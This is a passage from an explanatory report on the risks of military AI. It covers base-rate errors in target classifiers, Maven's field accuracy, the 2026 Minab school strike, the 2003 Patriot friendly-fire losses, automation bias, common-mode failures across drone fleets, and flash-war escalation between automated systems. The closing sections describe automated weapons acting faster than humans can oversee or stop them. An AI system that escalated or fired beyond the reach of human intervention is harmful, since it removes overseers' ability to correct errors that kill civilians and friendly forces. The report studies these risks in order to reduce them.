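In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson described a US Air Force experiment in which this problem occurred. The software had learned to find a single missile in images taken at an oblique angle, and the Air Force then tested it on images of several missiles taken from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the software was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time but reported about 90 per cent confidence. He attributed the errors to the training data, not the algorithm. He gave round numbers in a talk and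 did not say how many images the test used, so the gap between accuracy and confidence is better evidence than either figure.

### When few of the objects are hostile

The earlier example of the road with 50 tanks showed that a classifier can meet its specification and still flag many civilian vehicles. Where hostile objects are rarer, most of its alarms can be false. Suppose a drone surveys 1,000 objects, of which 10 are hostile, and its classifier detects 95 per cent of hostile objects but also flags 5 per cent of harmless ones. On average it flags 9.5 hostile objects and 49.5 harmless ones, so only about 16 per cent of the flagged objects are hostile.

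The result depends heavily on how common hostile objects are, which statisticians call the base rate:

| Hostile objects per 1,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged objects that are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 49.95 | 2% |

If engineers test the classifier on equal numbers of tanks and tractors, 95 per cent of its alarms will be correct. A commander who expects the same over farmland, where one object in a hundred is hostile, will greatly overestimate its reliability, because only about 16 per cent of its alarms will be correct there even if its error rates stay the same.

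If 10 of 1,000 objects are hostile, detecting all 10 would raise the share of alarms that are correct only from 16 to 17 per cent. To make nine in ten alarms correct, the engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Adding a second sensor with the same error rates, and raising an alarm only when both flag an object, could increase the share to 78 per cent, but only if their errors are independent. If both sensors are cameras and both misread mud, the second may repeat all of the first's false alarms.

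American Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq in 2003 operated among far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Pentagon advisory panel that counted nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 friendly aircraft sorties in the first 30 days. If the batteries had wrongly flagged one sortie in a thousand, they would have raised 41 false alarms for nine real attacks. Their actual error rate was lower, but they shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen.

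The Patriot's software used written rules about how targets fly and had not learned from images, but the base-rate arithmetic applies to any classifier. The army expected heavy missile attack, so it had deployed the batteries to work largely automatically. When the crews faced many friendly aircraft instead, they were poorly placed to question what the system displayed. According to a later study quoted by Brookings, the operator approved the shot at the F/A-18 "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him".

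### Accuracy in the field

Armed forces publish few accuracy figures. The best-known come from tests of Maven's image recognition by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that the corps's soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in snow. The public account does not give the number of images, how long the soldiers had to look, or how often the soldiers or Maven mistook something else for a tank. Without that last figure, nobody can repeat the base-rate calculation for Maven.

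Civilian researchers have published fuller tests. In 2021 a group led by Pang Wei Koh and Shiori Sagawa released WILDS, a collection of tests for distribution shift. In one test, a network classifies sites in satellite images by 62 types of use, including military and educational. The researchers trained it on images from before 2013. It correctly classified about 60 per cent of unseen images from the same years, 53 per cent of images from 2016 onwards, and 32 per cent of those later images in Africa, the region where it did worst. The seven-point fall in the overall average does not show how poorly the network performed in Africa.

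Recognition models have improved a great deal since these tests, so the percentages do not describe how a 2026 system would score. The mechanism remains, but better and more varied training may have changed how far conditions can differ from those in training before it causes errors. Only a new test on military images would show the size of that change.

Terminal guidance for drones has a more encouraging record. Usually a pilot chooses the target on a screen, and software keeps the drone pointed at it during the final approach, when jamming often cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous guidance raised Ukrainian drones' success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

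Tracking a vehicle that has already been chosen is easier than recognising one. The software only has to follow a patch of the image from one frame to the next, without establishing whether it shows a tank or a tractor. Much of the gain from such software comes from no longer losing drones to jamming. A drone that hits the chosen vehicle four times in five may therefore have software that would be bad at choosing the vehicle itself.

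### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, 123 of them children, while Iranian state media gave higher figures. According to the reported findings, the strike resulted mainly from old data and people's decisions about that data, though news coverage has often treated it as an AI failure.

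The school stood on land that once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show that a wall separated the two at some point between 2013 and 2016, according to Brumfiel (2026), reporting for NPR. The site later got a playground and sports markings, and the school had a website and had been online for years. The American targeting database still listed it as a military facility. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* cites two people briefed on the military's preliminary findings, who said that Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, drew up the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

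The missiles apparently hit the locations their users had chosen. The UN mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and ruled out a stray missile, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The US government rejects the mission's report. Just Security identifies the weapon as the Tomahawk, which normally flies to coordinates that planners load before launch, so the missile did not need to recognise a school.

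People had several chances to correct the record. Officials familiar with the inquiry said that some intelligence analysts had noticed the changes at the site, but that nobody entered them in the main targeting database (Chennamkulath, 2026, *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*). Senator Tim Kaine wrote to Hegseth in July about reports that one analyst had raised doubts as early as 2019. The school nevertheless "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" (Kaine, 2026).

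The databases also contained warnings that information about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. Cohen explains the mistake without attributing any of it to AI.

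The evidence that AI played a part comes from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review, who spoke to Bloomberg. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises their account. Military records labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven then recommended it for attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The software had also cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts.

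Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes that a person made the final decision. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators were examining whether AI models or data programs were to blame. It added that Anthropic's Claude, which works with Maven to identify points of interest, does not directly create targets.

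According to these accounts, Maven repeated an error already in the records and helped it pass through a hurried process. They do not describe an image classifier mistaking a playground for a parade ground. The Minab case resembles distribution shift in that the world had changed since the record was made, but new training images would not have corrected the database entry. A planner working by hand from the same database could have chosen the same building.

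It is harder to say whether a slower process would have caught the mistake. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. If 1 per cent of the records behind a list of 1,000 targets were wrong, the list would contain ten mistaken targets. More time would have given someone the chance to look at a recent photograph, although the entry had already passed years of unhurried review.

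All of this could change when the Pentagon publishes its findings. An officer from outside Central Command reportedly submitted a first version in April. President Trump said in July that he did not think there could be "a conclusive report". By late October the department had not released any findings or said when it would.

### The comparison with people

Defenders of automated recognition argue that a classifier's error rate means little unless compared with the human rate on the same task, because people misidentify targets too. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook a climbing Iranian airliner for a descending fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. In August 2021 American analysts watched a white car in Kabul for hours before a drone strike on it killed ten civilians.

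Classifiers should be compared with soldiers on the same images, with the same mix of hostile and harmless objects. In a similar test by the 18th Airborne Corps, the soldiers scored 24 points higher. A newer model might beat them, particularly when the soldiers are late in a shift or have only a second to look. The comparison should count false alarms separately from missed targets, since a classifier that misses fewer tanks than a soldier may still cause more attacks on tractors.

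Human pilots and a neural network can have the same average error rate but pose different risks, because drones running the same network can all make the same mistake. Suppose 100 drones each encounter a similar snow-covered tractor. If each drone has its own pilot, and pilots misjudge such objects 5 per cent of the time, about five drones will attack. If all 100 use the same network, and the snow-covered tractor is among the 5 per cent of objects it gets wrong, all 100 may attack. An average error rate does not show the risk of such a common-mode failure.

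Most forces want a machine to recommend and a person to approve, but the pair can do worse than the person alone if the person stops checking. According to Brookings, John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who helped the US Army study the Patriot shootdowns, concluded that people are bad at monitoring an automated system and stepping in when it errs. A fair trial would therefore test the person and machine together under realistic time pressure, with enough cases to distinguish a real difference in performance from chance.

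### Remedies and their limits

Engineers can address the cause of these errors by retraining the classifier on images from the field, such as images of snow if it fails in snow. Correct labels are hard to get, however. A drone that destroys itself on impact sends back at most its last frame, and someone still has to find out what it hit. Strikes also produce evidence mainly about objects that the software labelled hostile, so tanks it mistook for tractors may never enter the new training set. Meanwhile, the enemy changes its vehicles. Retraining can also make a model worse in conditions where no one has retested it.

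A classifier can instead abstain on uncertain cases and pass them to a person. A threshold on its confidence score won't identify these cases reliably, because the truck in deep mud scored 99 per cent. Engineers can add a separate check that measures how far an image lies from the training data, which would probably flag the muddy truck. Such checks miss some unfamiliar objects and reject some ordinary ones. They also add to the operator's work: if the software processes 1,000 objects in an hour and passes on 100, one operator has 36 seconds for each. A drone that has lost its radio link can't pass objects to an operator, so if it abstains on a real target, it lets the target go.

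Commanders can also limit where and for how long a weapon may search. Keeping it over a stretch of front line that civilians have left raises the base rate, the share of objects that are hostile. When one object in a hundred is hostile, about 16 per cent of the objects the classifier flags are hostile, but when half are, the same classifier is right about 95 per cent of the time it flags something. A short time limit makes it less likely that refugees or an ambulance will arrive during the search. These limits work regardless of how the network was built, but they depend on accurate knowledge of the area. In Minab the record placed the school inside a military compound, so a rule confining attacks to military compounds would have permitted the strike.

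Brookings describes another option from Larry Lewis, who wrote a 2019 study of AI and civilian harm. An uncrewed system can risk waiting or moving closer before it fires, because no crew dies if the enemy shoots first. This approach loses drones, and it does not help with a cruise missile aimed at fixed coordinates.

The obvious remedy for stale records is an expiry date, after which nobody may use an entry until an analyst has compared it with a recent image. Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Software that compares thousands of entries with new satellite images could plausibly find a playground that overworked analysts miss. It would have to use the images themselves, because a check that relies on the same database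 will confirm the same mistake. Someone must also act on the result, since commanders had warnings about old data before the Minab strike and went ahead.

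## Accidents from interactions within one side's forces

Small faults in an aircraft, a missile battery and the radio link between them can each be harmless alone but together kill the aircraft's crew. Investigators then find no single machine to blame and no enemy involved. The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known account of such accidents in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, which grew out of the 1979 near-disaster at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

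### Normal accident theory

Perrow argues that a system with both complex interactions and tight coupling will eventually have an accident that nobody foresaw or could stop in time. Interactions are complex when parts of the system affect each other in sequences that nobody planned and that operators can't see or quickly understand. Tight coupling means that the links between parts are so fast or rigid that a fault spreads before anyone can intervene. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are very rare.

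The first premise rests partly on the number of possible combinations. A system with 1,000 parts has about 500,000 pairs of parts and 166 million groups of three. Engineers can test every part and many of the pairs, but not every group of three in all weathers and states of repair. Nearly all the combinations are harmless, but Perrow claims that some that nobody examined will be harmful.

The second premise is that operators have little time to correct problems. A university also has complex interactions, but if two departments book the same hall, someone has days to sort it out, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island had seconds. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, retells the accident from Perrow's book. A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left one of their valves closed,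 and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. A relief valve then opened as designed but stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds, but the operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the stuck one.

Perrow also thought that no organisation could manage such a system well. Tight coupling requires central control and drilled, immediate responses, but complex interactions require people on the spot who are free to stop and think, and a crew trained for one will tend to be bad at the other.

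Calling an accident "inevitable", as Perrow and his followers do, is a weaker claim than it seems, because any accident with a fixed chance above zero becomes nearly certain with enough exposure. If a missile battery has a one-in-a-million chance of misclassifying a friendly aircraft each time it observes one, it has an 86 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in two million observations, however simple the battery is. The theory depends on the stronger claim that engineers can neither estimate the chance beforehand nor keep reducing it by repairing the faults they find, partly because each new safety device adds parts that can interact with the rest. Critics mostly dispute this claim.

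### Organisations that seldom fail

In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley studied organisations that seemed to be exceptions to Perrow's theory, including American aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. A carrier lands jets about a minute apart on a moving deck crowded with fuel and bombs, and its young crew changes constantly, yet it has few serious accidents. The researchers found that crews rehearsed continually, reported their own mistakes and deferred to whoever knew most about a problem, regardless of rank. A junior sailor who saw a hazard could halt a landing. Those in charge controlled routine work but let the people on the spot make decisions in an emergency, a combination Perrow had thought unworkable.

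Perrow argued that accident rates can't be zero, and these findings show that they can be very low, so both sides could be right. Whether a force at war can copy the carriers matters more. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, points out that in many of the military operations studied, such as flying without combat, safety did not have to compete with other goals. In combat it can, since an air-defence crew that holds fire to protect friendly aircraft may let a missile through.

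John Hawley, the army psychologist, admires high-reliability organisations but doubts that the army has built one. Patriot units were not high-reliability organisations in 2003, and they still were not when Hawley (2017) reviewed 35 years of work on the system in *Patriot Wars*. The army moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient. Hawley adds that several of the organisations known for high reliability had to create subcultures that put them at odds with their parent services.

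### The case that autonomous weapons fit

Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on its policy for autonomous systems, argues that autonomous weapons meet both of Perrow's conditions. Their software reacts to a battlefield that testers cannot fully reproduce, so interactions are complex. Removing the pause in which a person approves each attack tightens the coupling. Scharre measures the result as "damage potential", the harm a system can do from when it starts to go wrong until someone corrects it.

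The American HARM missile and the Israeli Harpy drone both home in on radars. A HARM flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its crew already knows about, while a Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If the same fault made both treat friendly radars as hostile, the Harpy would have over thirty times as long to find one. Each weapon can destroy only one radar, but a reusable drone that carried several missiles and could fire them without human approval could repeat the mistake until it ran out of missiles. An operator who had to approve each shot might notice the mistake after the first.

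UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, reached a similar conclusion in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), but was less hopeful about the operator's ability to intervene. The paper draws on aviation research showing that more automation sometimes made the operator's job harder, because people had to work out what the machine was doing before they could correct it.

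Scharre's argument does not apply equally to every autonomous weapon. He concedes that the risks of a very simple one may be manageable if commanders restrict where they use it. A swarm of cheap drones is also loosely coupled in one respect, because the others keep flying when one crashes. In the Lieber Institute's *Implications of Emergent Behavior for Ethical AI Principles for Defense*, Daniel Trusilo argues that a swarm can become more reliable as its individual drones become less predictable, because the enemy finds it harder to stop. Reliability here means that the swarm achieves its objective, but a commander may also care about each drone's route, including which villages it flies over.

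The evidence is also limited because the reactors, spacecraft and Patriot batteries all had human operators when they failed. Their accidents show that complex systems can fail despite human supervision, but not how much worse the same systems would perform without it.

### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when an American Patriot battery shot it down, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile (a type that homes in on radars) diving at the battery. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, got no reply and fired, as their rules allowed.

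The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), listed eight contributory factors and indicated, for most of them, how much difference a change would have made.

| Link | What went wrong | What the inquiry concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Classification rules | The computer used broad criteria covering anti-radiation missiles from around the world | The criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq had |
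| The Tornado's IFF | It had a fault, probably in the power supply, that the cockpit did not show | A working encrypted reply would have prevented the engagement |
| The battery's IFF | It lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted mode | This made the accident more likely |
| Communications | The battery's equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbour | A fuller picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft |
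| Firing doctrine and training | The army trained crews to fire early and trust the system | If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft |
| Routing | Planners did not allow for the positions of Patriot batteries | The Tornado might have taken another route |

A link was necessary if the accident would not have happened without it, with everything else unchanged. The failed IFF reply was necessary by that test, and the quick shot probably was too. The inquiry was less definite about the other links. Several links can be necessary, so identifying one does not rule out the others.

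The link that an investigator calls "the cause" affects who has to change. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the British aircraft's transponder, the device that answers IFF queries. That is consistent with the British findings and implies that the Royal Air Force should repair its aircraft, but the British list also implies that the US Army should rewrite its software and retrain its crews.

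Changing the firing doctrine was probably more important than repairing one aircraft's power supply, because a crew that doesn't treat a silent transponder as strong evidence of an enemy is safer for every aircraft whose transponder is broken. The Defense Science Board (2005), the Pentagon panel that reviewed Patriot's performance, found that the encrypted IFF mode had "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises. Silent transponders must therefore have been fairly common.

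The Tornado case only partly fits Perrow's theory, because the combination of faults was unexpected but most of the individual faults were not. Ding notes that Patriot's operational tests had already shown that the system could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and attributes the failure to fix this to how the army buys software.

### The F/A-18

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any Patriot fired. Batteries therefore kept their computers in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. On 2 April, according to Hawley, the system showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the error to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."

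The director meant only to ready the launchers, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires at whatever the computer has classed as a threat. The director either did not know that the batteries were in this mode or forgot. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile, found none and locked on to an American F/A-18, and the interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

This is a much better example of a normal accident than the Tornado. The standby rule was a sensible precaution that by itself made firing less likely. Combined with automatic mode, however, it meant that an instruction to prepare caused the system to fire. Automatic mode also gave operators few chances to intervene. Hawley learned from one of the contractor's engineers that its logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where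 there would be no friendly aircraft to hit.

Central Command's published summary differs from Hawley's account, in which the operators tracked a target that did not exist and the director did not mean to fire. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre each mistook the F/A-18 itself for a missile. Their agreement made the operators "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

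Theodore Postol, a missile-defence specialist at MIT, proposed a hypothesis that might partly reconcile the two accounts. He suggested in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) that neighbouring batteries picked up each other's radar signals. This could have created false targets that the computers then matched with real aircraft nearby. He also thought the interceptors had a homing fault, since they changed course sharply to reach planes far from where the supposed missiles should have been.

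Which links in the chain were necessary for the accident depends on which account is right. If Hawley is correct, removing any one of the false track, the order, the automatic mode or the seeker's lock on the F/A-18 would have saved the pilot. If Central Command is correct, the automatic mode may not have mattered, because the command centre intended to fire. The second battery's confirmation would then be more important. As with the two sensors in the earlier example, agreement between the batteries is strong evidence only if their errors are independent. Two radars of the same design, close together and exposed to the same interference, can easily make the same error.

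### Misreading a system that works

In 1988, the crew of the *Vincennes* mistook a climbing Iranian airliner for a descending fighter, even though Aegis, the cruiser's combat system, correctly showed the aircraft climbing. Ding describes two ways this could have happened without Aegis malfunctioning.

One explanation is that the crew of the *Vincennes* received information about the wrong aircraft. Aegis gave each aircraft a track number. The airliner was first labelled 4474 on the *Vincennes*, while the frigate *Sides*, another American ship, was tracking it as 4131. The linked computers may have recognised the duplicate, kept 4131 and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. When someone on the *Vincennes* asked what 4474 was doing, meaning the airliner, the computer correctly reported that the Navy plane was descending.

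The other, simpler explanation is that someone may have mistaken the shrinking distance to the aircraft for a shrinking altitude. The display gave an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare successive readings in their heads or on paper. While the contractor was designing Aegis, Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served on ships with earlier versions of the system, argued unsuccessfully for a rate-of-change indicator.

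The Navy's investigators emphasised stress and "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack interpret the evidence to fit one. Later studies put more weight on the displays and the amount of information the crew had to absorb. Both explanations can be true, because a tired crew that expects an attack is more likely to misread a bad display. About four minutes passed between the airliner's appearance on radar and the decision to fire, so the crew had little time to notice that two people were using the same number for different aircraft.

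### Trusting the machine too much

On the *Vincennes*, people drew the wrong conclusion from a machine's correct output. The more common worry is automation bias, in which people accept a machine's wrong output without checking it against other information they have. Hawley blames it for much of what happened in 2003. The army had decided that crews should trust Patriot without question and had trained them mainly in rote drills. According to an army briefing that year, described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened officers' skill at keeping track of aircraft.

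The effect was large in an early laboratory study. In 1999 the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues had 80 students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computer that prompted them when something needed attention. Students with the computer missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to mention, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. When the gauges showed that the computer's recommendation was wrong, students still followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

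In a much larger experiment, published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, received advice that supposedly came from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that a short introductory course on AI could make operators more likely to trust it too much, though the study compared people with different backgrounds and did not test training.

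The participants in these studies were students and members of the public whose mistakes would not kill anyone, so the percentages don't transfer to a missile crew. The studies also gave participants something to check the advice against, whereas the battery that the Tornado was approaching had no data link, received no IFF reply and had about a minute to act. Ding doubts that more experienced operators would have done much better. Deferring to a machine is a bias only if the operator has better evidence, and without it a sceptical operator would have to guess.

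Automation bias also undermines the common practice of calculating safety as if the computer and its operator were independent safeguards. Suppose a computer wrongly classes one friendly aircraft in 1,000 as hostile, and an operator working independently would miss one in ten of those errors. Multiplying the two rates gives one wrongful attack per 10,000 friendly aircraft. If the operator instead accepts whatever the computer displays, the rate remains one in 1,000.

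### Many units failing together

Multiplying failure rates is also misleading for a fleet of identical weapons. Suppose each of 100 drones has a 1 per cent chance of failing on a sortie. If the failures are independent, an average of one drone fails per sortie, and the chance that ten or more fail on the same sortie is about one in 13 million. Now suppose the drones can fail only through a software error they all share, and the conditions that trigger it occur on 1 per cent of sorties. The failure rate for each drone and the average number of failures per sortie are unchanged, but all 100 drones fail together on one sortie in a hundred.

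This is a common-mode failure, as when a whole fleet is grounded because all its licences expire on the same day. Even if a shared error accounts for only a tenth of each drone's failures, the chance of losing ten or more at once is about one in 1,000, some 13,000 times what it would be if the drones failed independently. A specification of 99 per cent reliability does not distinguish between these fleets.

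Scharre considers this the main difference between autonomous weapons and soldiers, whose mistakes vary more, as the pilots' did in the earlier snow-covered tractor example. Scharre's worst case is "mass fratricide", in which many weapons turn on their own side before anyone can stop them. There is no public record of this happening. Soldiers' mistakes aren't fully independent either, since soldiers who learned the same wrong rule will all apply it, as Patriot crews did.

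In May 2026, about 1,000 drones were flying in a light show over Darling Harbour during the Vivid Sydney festival when many left formation and almost 90 fell into the water. Nobody was hurt. Mejias and Roberts (2026), in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work*, report that the failure has been blamed on radio interference, not a software error. If each drone had had an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, about ten would have fallen, and 90 would have been practically impossible. More than 900 drones still stayed in the air, so a shared cause doesn't always affect every unit it reaches.

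### Friendly fire in recent conflicts

Modern forces still misidentify their own aircraft. On 22 December 2024 the American cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. The Navy's investigation, quoted by Task & Purpose, called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and found that action "at multiple levels" could have prevented the accident. Janes reported that the investigation listed too little joint training between the cruiser and the rest of the carrier group among the causes.

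The Iran war of 2026 has brought further losses. The United States and Kuwait acknowledged a friendly-fire incident over Kuwait in which one American pilot had to eject. Early accounts disagreed about whether a Kuwaiti Patriot or a Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible. About a month later, a surface-to-air missile hit the same pilot's jet over Iran, according to CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026). Aviation Week's *Friendly Fire Caused U.S. Air Force F-16 Crash Near Iran* (2026) reports that Central Command also attributes the loss of an American F-16 near Iran on 4 December to friendly fire.

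None of these accounts reports that AI played a part. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* draws a lesson about AI in its title, but it appeared before the two governments had explained what happened. For now, the incidents are better evidence that allied forces with expensive, compatible equipment still can't always tell each other from the enemy. AI systems would have the same problem, and making decisions faster from the same poor identification would not make them more accurate.

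### Loosening the coupling

If an accident needs both complex interactions and tight coupling, an armed force can reduce the risk by loosening the coupling, which is often easier than simplifying the interactions.

A delay between classification and firing gives the system time to correct errors. The Tornado would probably have survived if there had been one, since its changing flight path would soon have stopped matching the computer's criteria. But a delay is safe only if the system can safely do nothing in the meantime. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, analyses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the collision, but it was designed to wait one second before responding, to screen out false alarms. Uber had also switched off the manufacturer's emergency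 brake. Delay is similarly dangerous for an air-defence battery when the missile on its screen is real.

Separate channels of information make it less likely that one fault will mislead everyone. The Defense Science Board wanted safe return corridors, so that a pilot with a dead transponder could still use the aircraft's position to show it was friendly. The British inquiry's reviewer recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a controller after take-off. These checks help only if they don't share a weakness. The Tornado had two IFF modes, but if the power failure disabled both, loading the missing codes into the Patriot battery's computer would have made no difference.

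Using different software across the fleet is the direct remedy for common-mode failure, but it involves a trade-off. Suppose a commander divides the 100 drones evenly between two programs, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a fatal error. The chance of losing the whole fleet falls from one in 100 to one in 10,000, but the chance of losing at least half of it roughly doubles, to 2 per cent. The programs' errors may also not be independent. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of 27 versions of a simple anti-missile program, each written separately from the same specification. Over a million test cases, versions failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance, because different programmers found the same parts of the problem hard. Two neural networks trained on the same photographs would probably share mistakes too.

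Someone must also have the authority to stop an engagement, and must use it. During the *Gettysburg* incident, a voice on the radio called, "Stop shooting at us." *Five minutes of chaos* (Marine Corps Times, 2025) reports that the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. A stop button would not have helped until the crew understood what they were doing.

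After the F/A-18's loss in 2003, the US Air Force went further and took away Patriot crews' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Patriot launched no more missiles in that campaign, so it shot down no more friendly aircraft. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission, and that the rule was never tested against them because Iraq, luckily, fired no more.

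## Escalation between opposing automated systems

When opposing forces have automated systems that respond to each other, no commander can restrain both sides with a single order in the way that the US Air Force could restrain every Patriot crew. A flash war is a hypothetical conflict that such systems start or widen faster than people can stop it.

### The flash-war argument

Writers have made the argument since at least 2015, when Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* appeared. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, from a centre at the University of Pennsylvania, is a later version. The reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

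1. Each side automates some of its responses to the other's actions.
2. Neither side can test its software against the software the other will really use.
3. The responses come faster than people can understand them and step in.
4. A small incident can therefore grow into a large one before anyone stops it.

Defense One gives an example from computer networks. Country A breaks into country B's network to steal information. B's defences automatically trace the intrusion and attack A's computers, and A's defences respond in the same way. The attacks multiply until they pass a limit beyond which the software may strike networks that had no part in the original intrusion, even though nobody in either country has decided to start a cyber-war.

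Armed forces already automate their defence against missiles. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on American warships, can fire at an incoming missile without the crew's approval, because waiting for approval could mean losing the ship, as Leys (2018) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*. But destroying the missile does no harm to the country that launched it, so the exchange can end there. Escalation requires automated responses that hit the other side. The radar-hunting Harpy drone comes close to such a response. Retaliatory hacking is technically possible, though Defense One noted in 2015 that it was not American policy. The public record therefore contains much better evidence of automated defence than of automated counter-attack.

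People may also respond almost automatically to a system's warning. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law imagines a system that warns of Russian tanks crossing the Suwalki Gap, the strip of Poland and Lithuania between Belarus and the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, and proposes several responses. With only minutes to decide, commanders can't check the warning and may approve one of the proposals anyway. Requiring their approval would slow an exchange between opposing systems, but might not make the responses any more cautious.

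The premise about testing is the strongest, because armed forces keep their software secret and keep changing it. Leys adds that lessons from two older systems may not apply to their successors. A force can rehearse against captured equipment or copies of its own software, but neither is the system it will face. Still, being unable to predict how two systems will interact is no reason to expect them to fight, since they might equally well both hold back.

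The time available to react varies with the kind of conflict. Software can respond to a network attack in a fraction of a second. An air-defence crew may have a minute, and people have longer when a drone has to fly to its target.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion also depends on how forcefully each system responds to an attack. Two very fast systems that always responded with slightly less force than they received would end an incident before anyone had to intervene.

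### A feedback model

A simple model shows how the size of each side's responses affects escalation. Side A always responds with an action *a* times the size of side B's last action, and side B responds with one *b* times the size of side A's. Size could be measured in drones launched or servers attacked. If A starts with an action of size 1, B responds with one of size *b*, and A then responds with one of size *ab*. Each round trip multiplies the size of A's action by *ab*, so after *n* round trips it is (*ab*)^*n*. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the mechanism.

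| Responses | A's action after 5 round trips | After 13 round trips | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides answer with 0.8 times the last action | 0.11 | 0.003 | Dies out |
| Both answer with 1.1 times | 2.6 | 11.9 | Grows without limit |
| A answers with 1.5 times, B with 0.6 times | 0.59 | 0.25 | Dies out |
| Both answer with 1.1 times, but A never goes above 5 | 2.6 | 5 | A stays at 5, B at 5.5 |

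At a ratio of 1.1, each side's response is only 10 per cent larger than the other's last action, and its commanders might well consider that proportionate. But after 13 round trips, A's action is more than ten times its original size. If each response takes one second, this growth takes 26 seconds.

If A responds with 1.5 times the force it receives and B responds with 0.6 times, each of A's responses is 0.9 times its previous one, so the exchange shrinks even though A overreacts every time. One side can therefore stop the growth without the other's agreement, but it comes off worse in every exchange.

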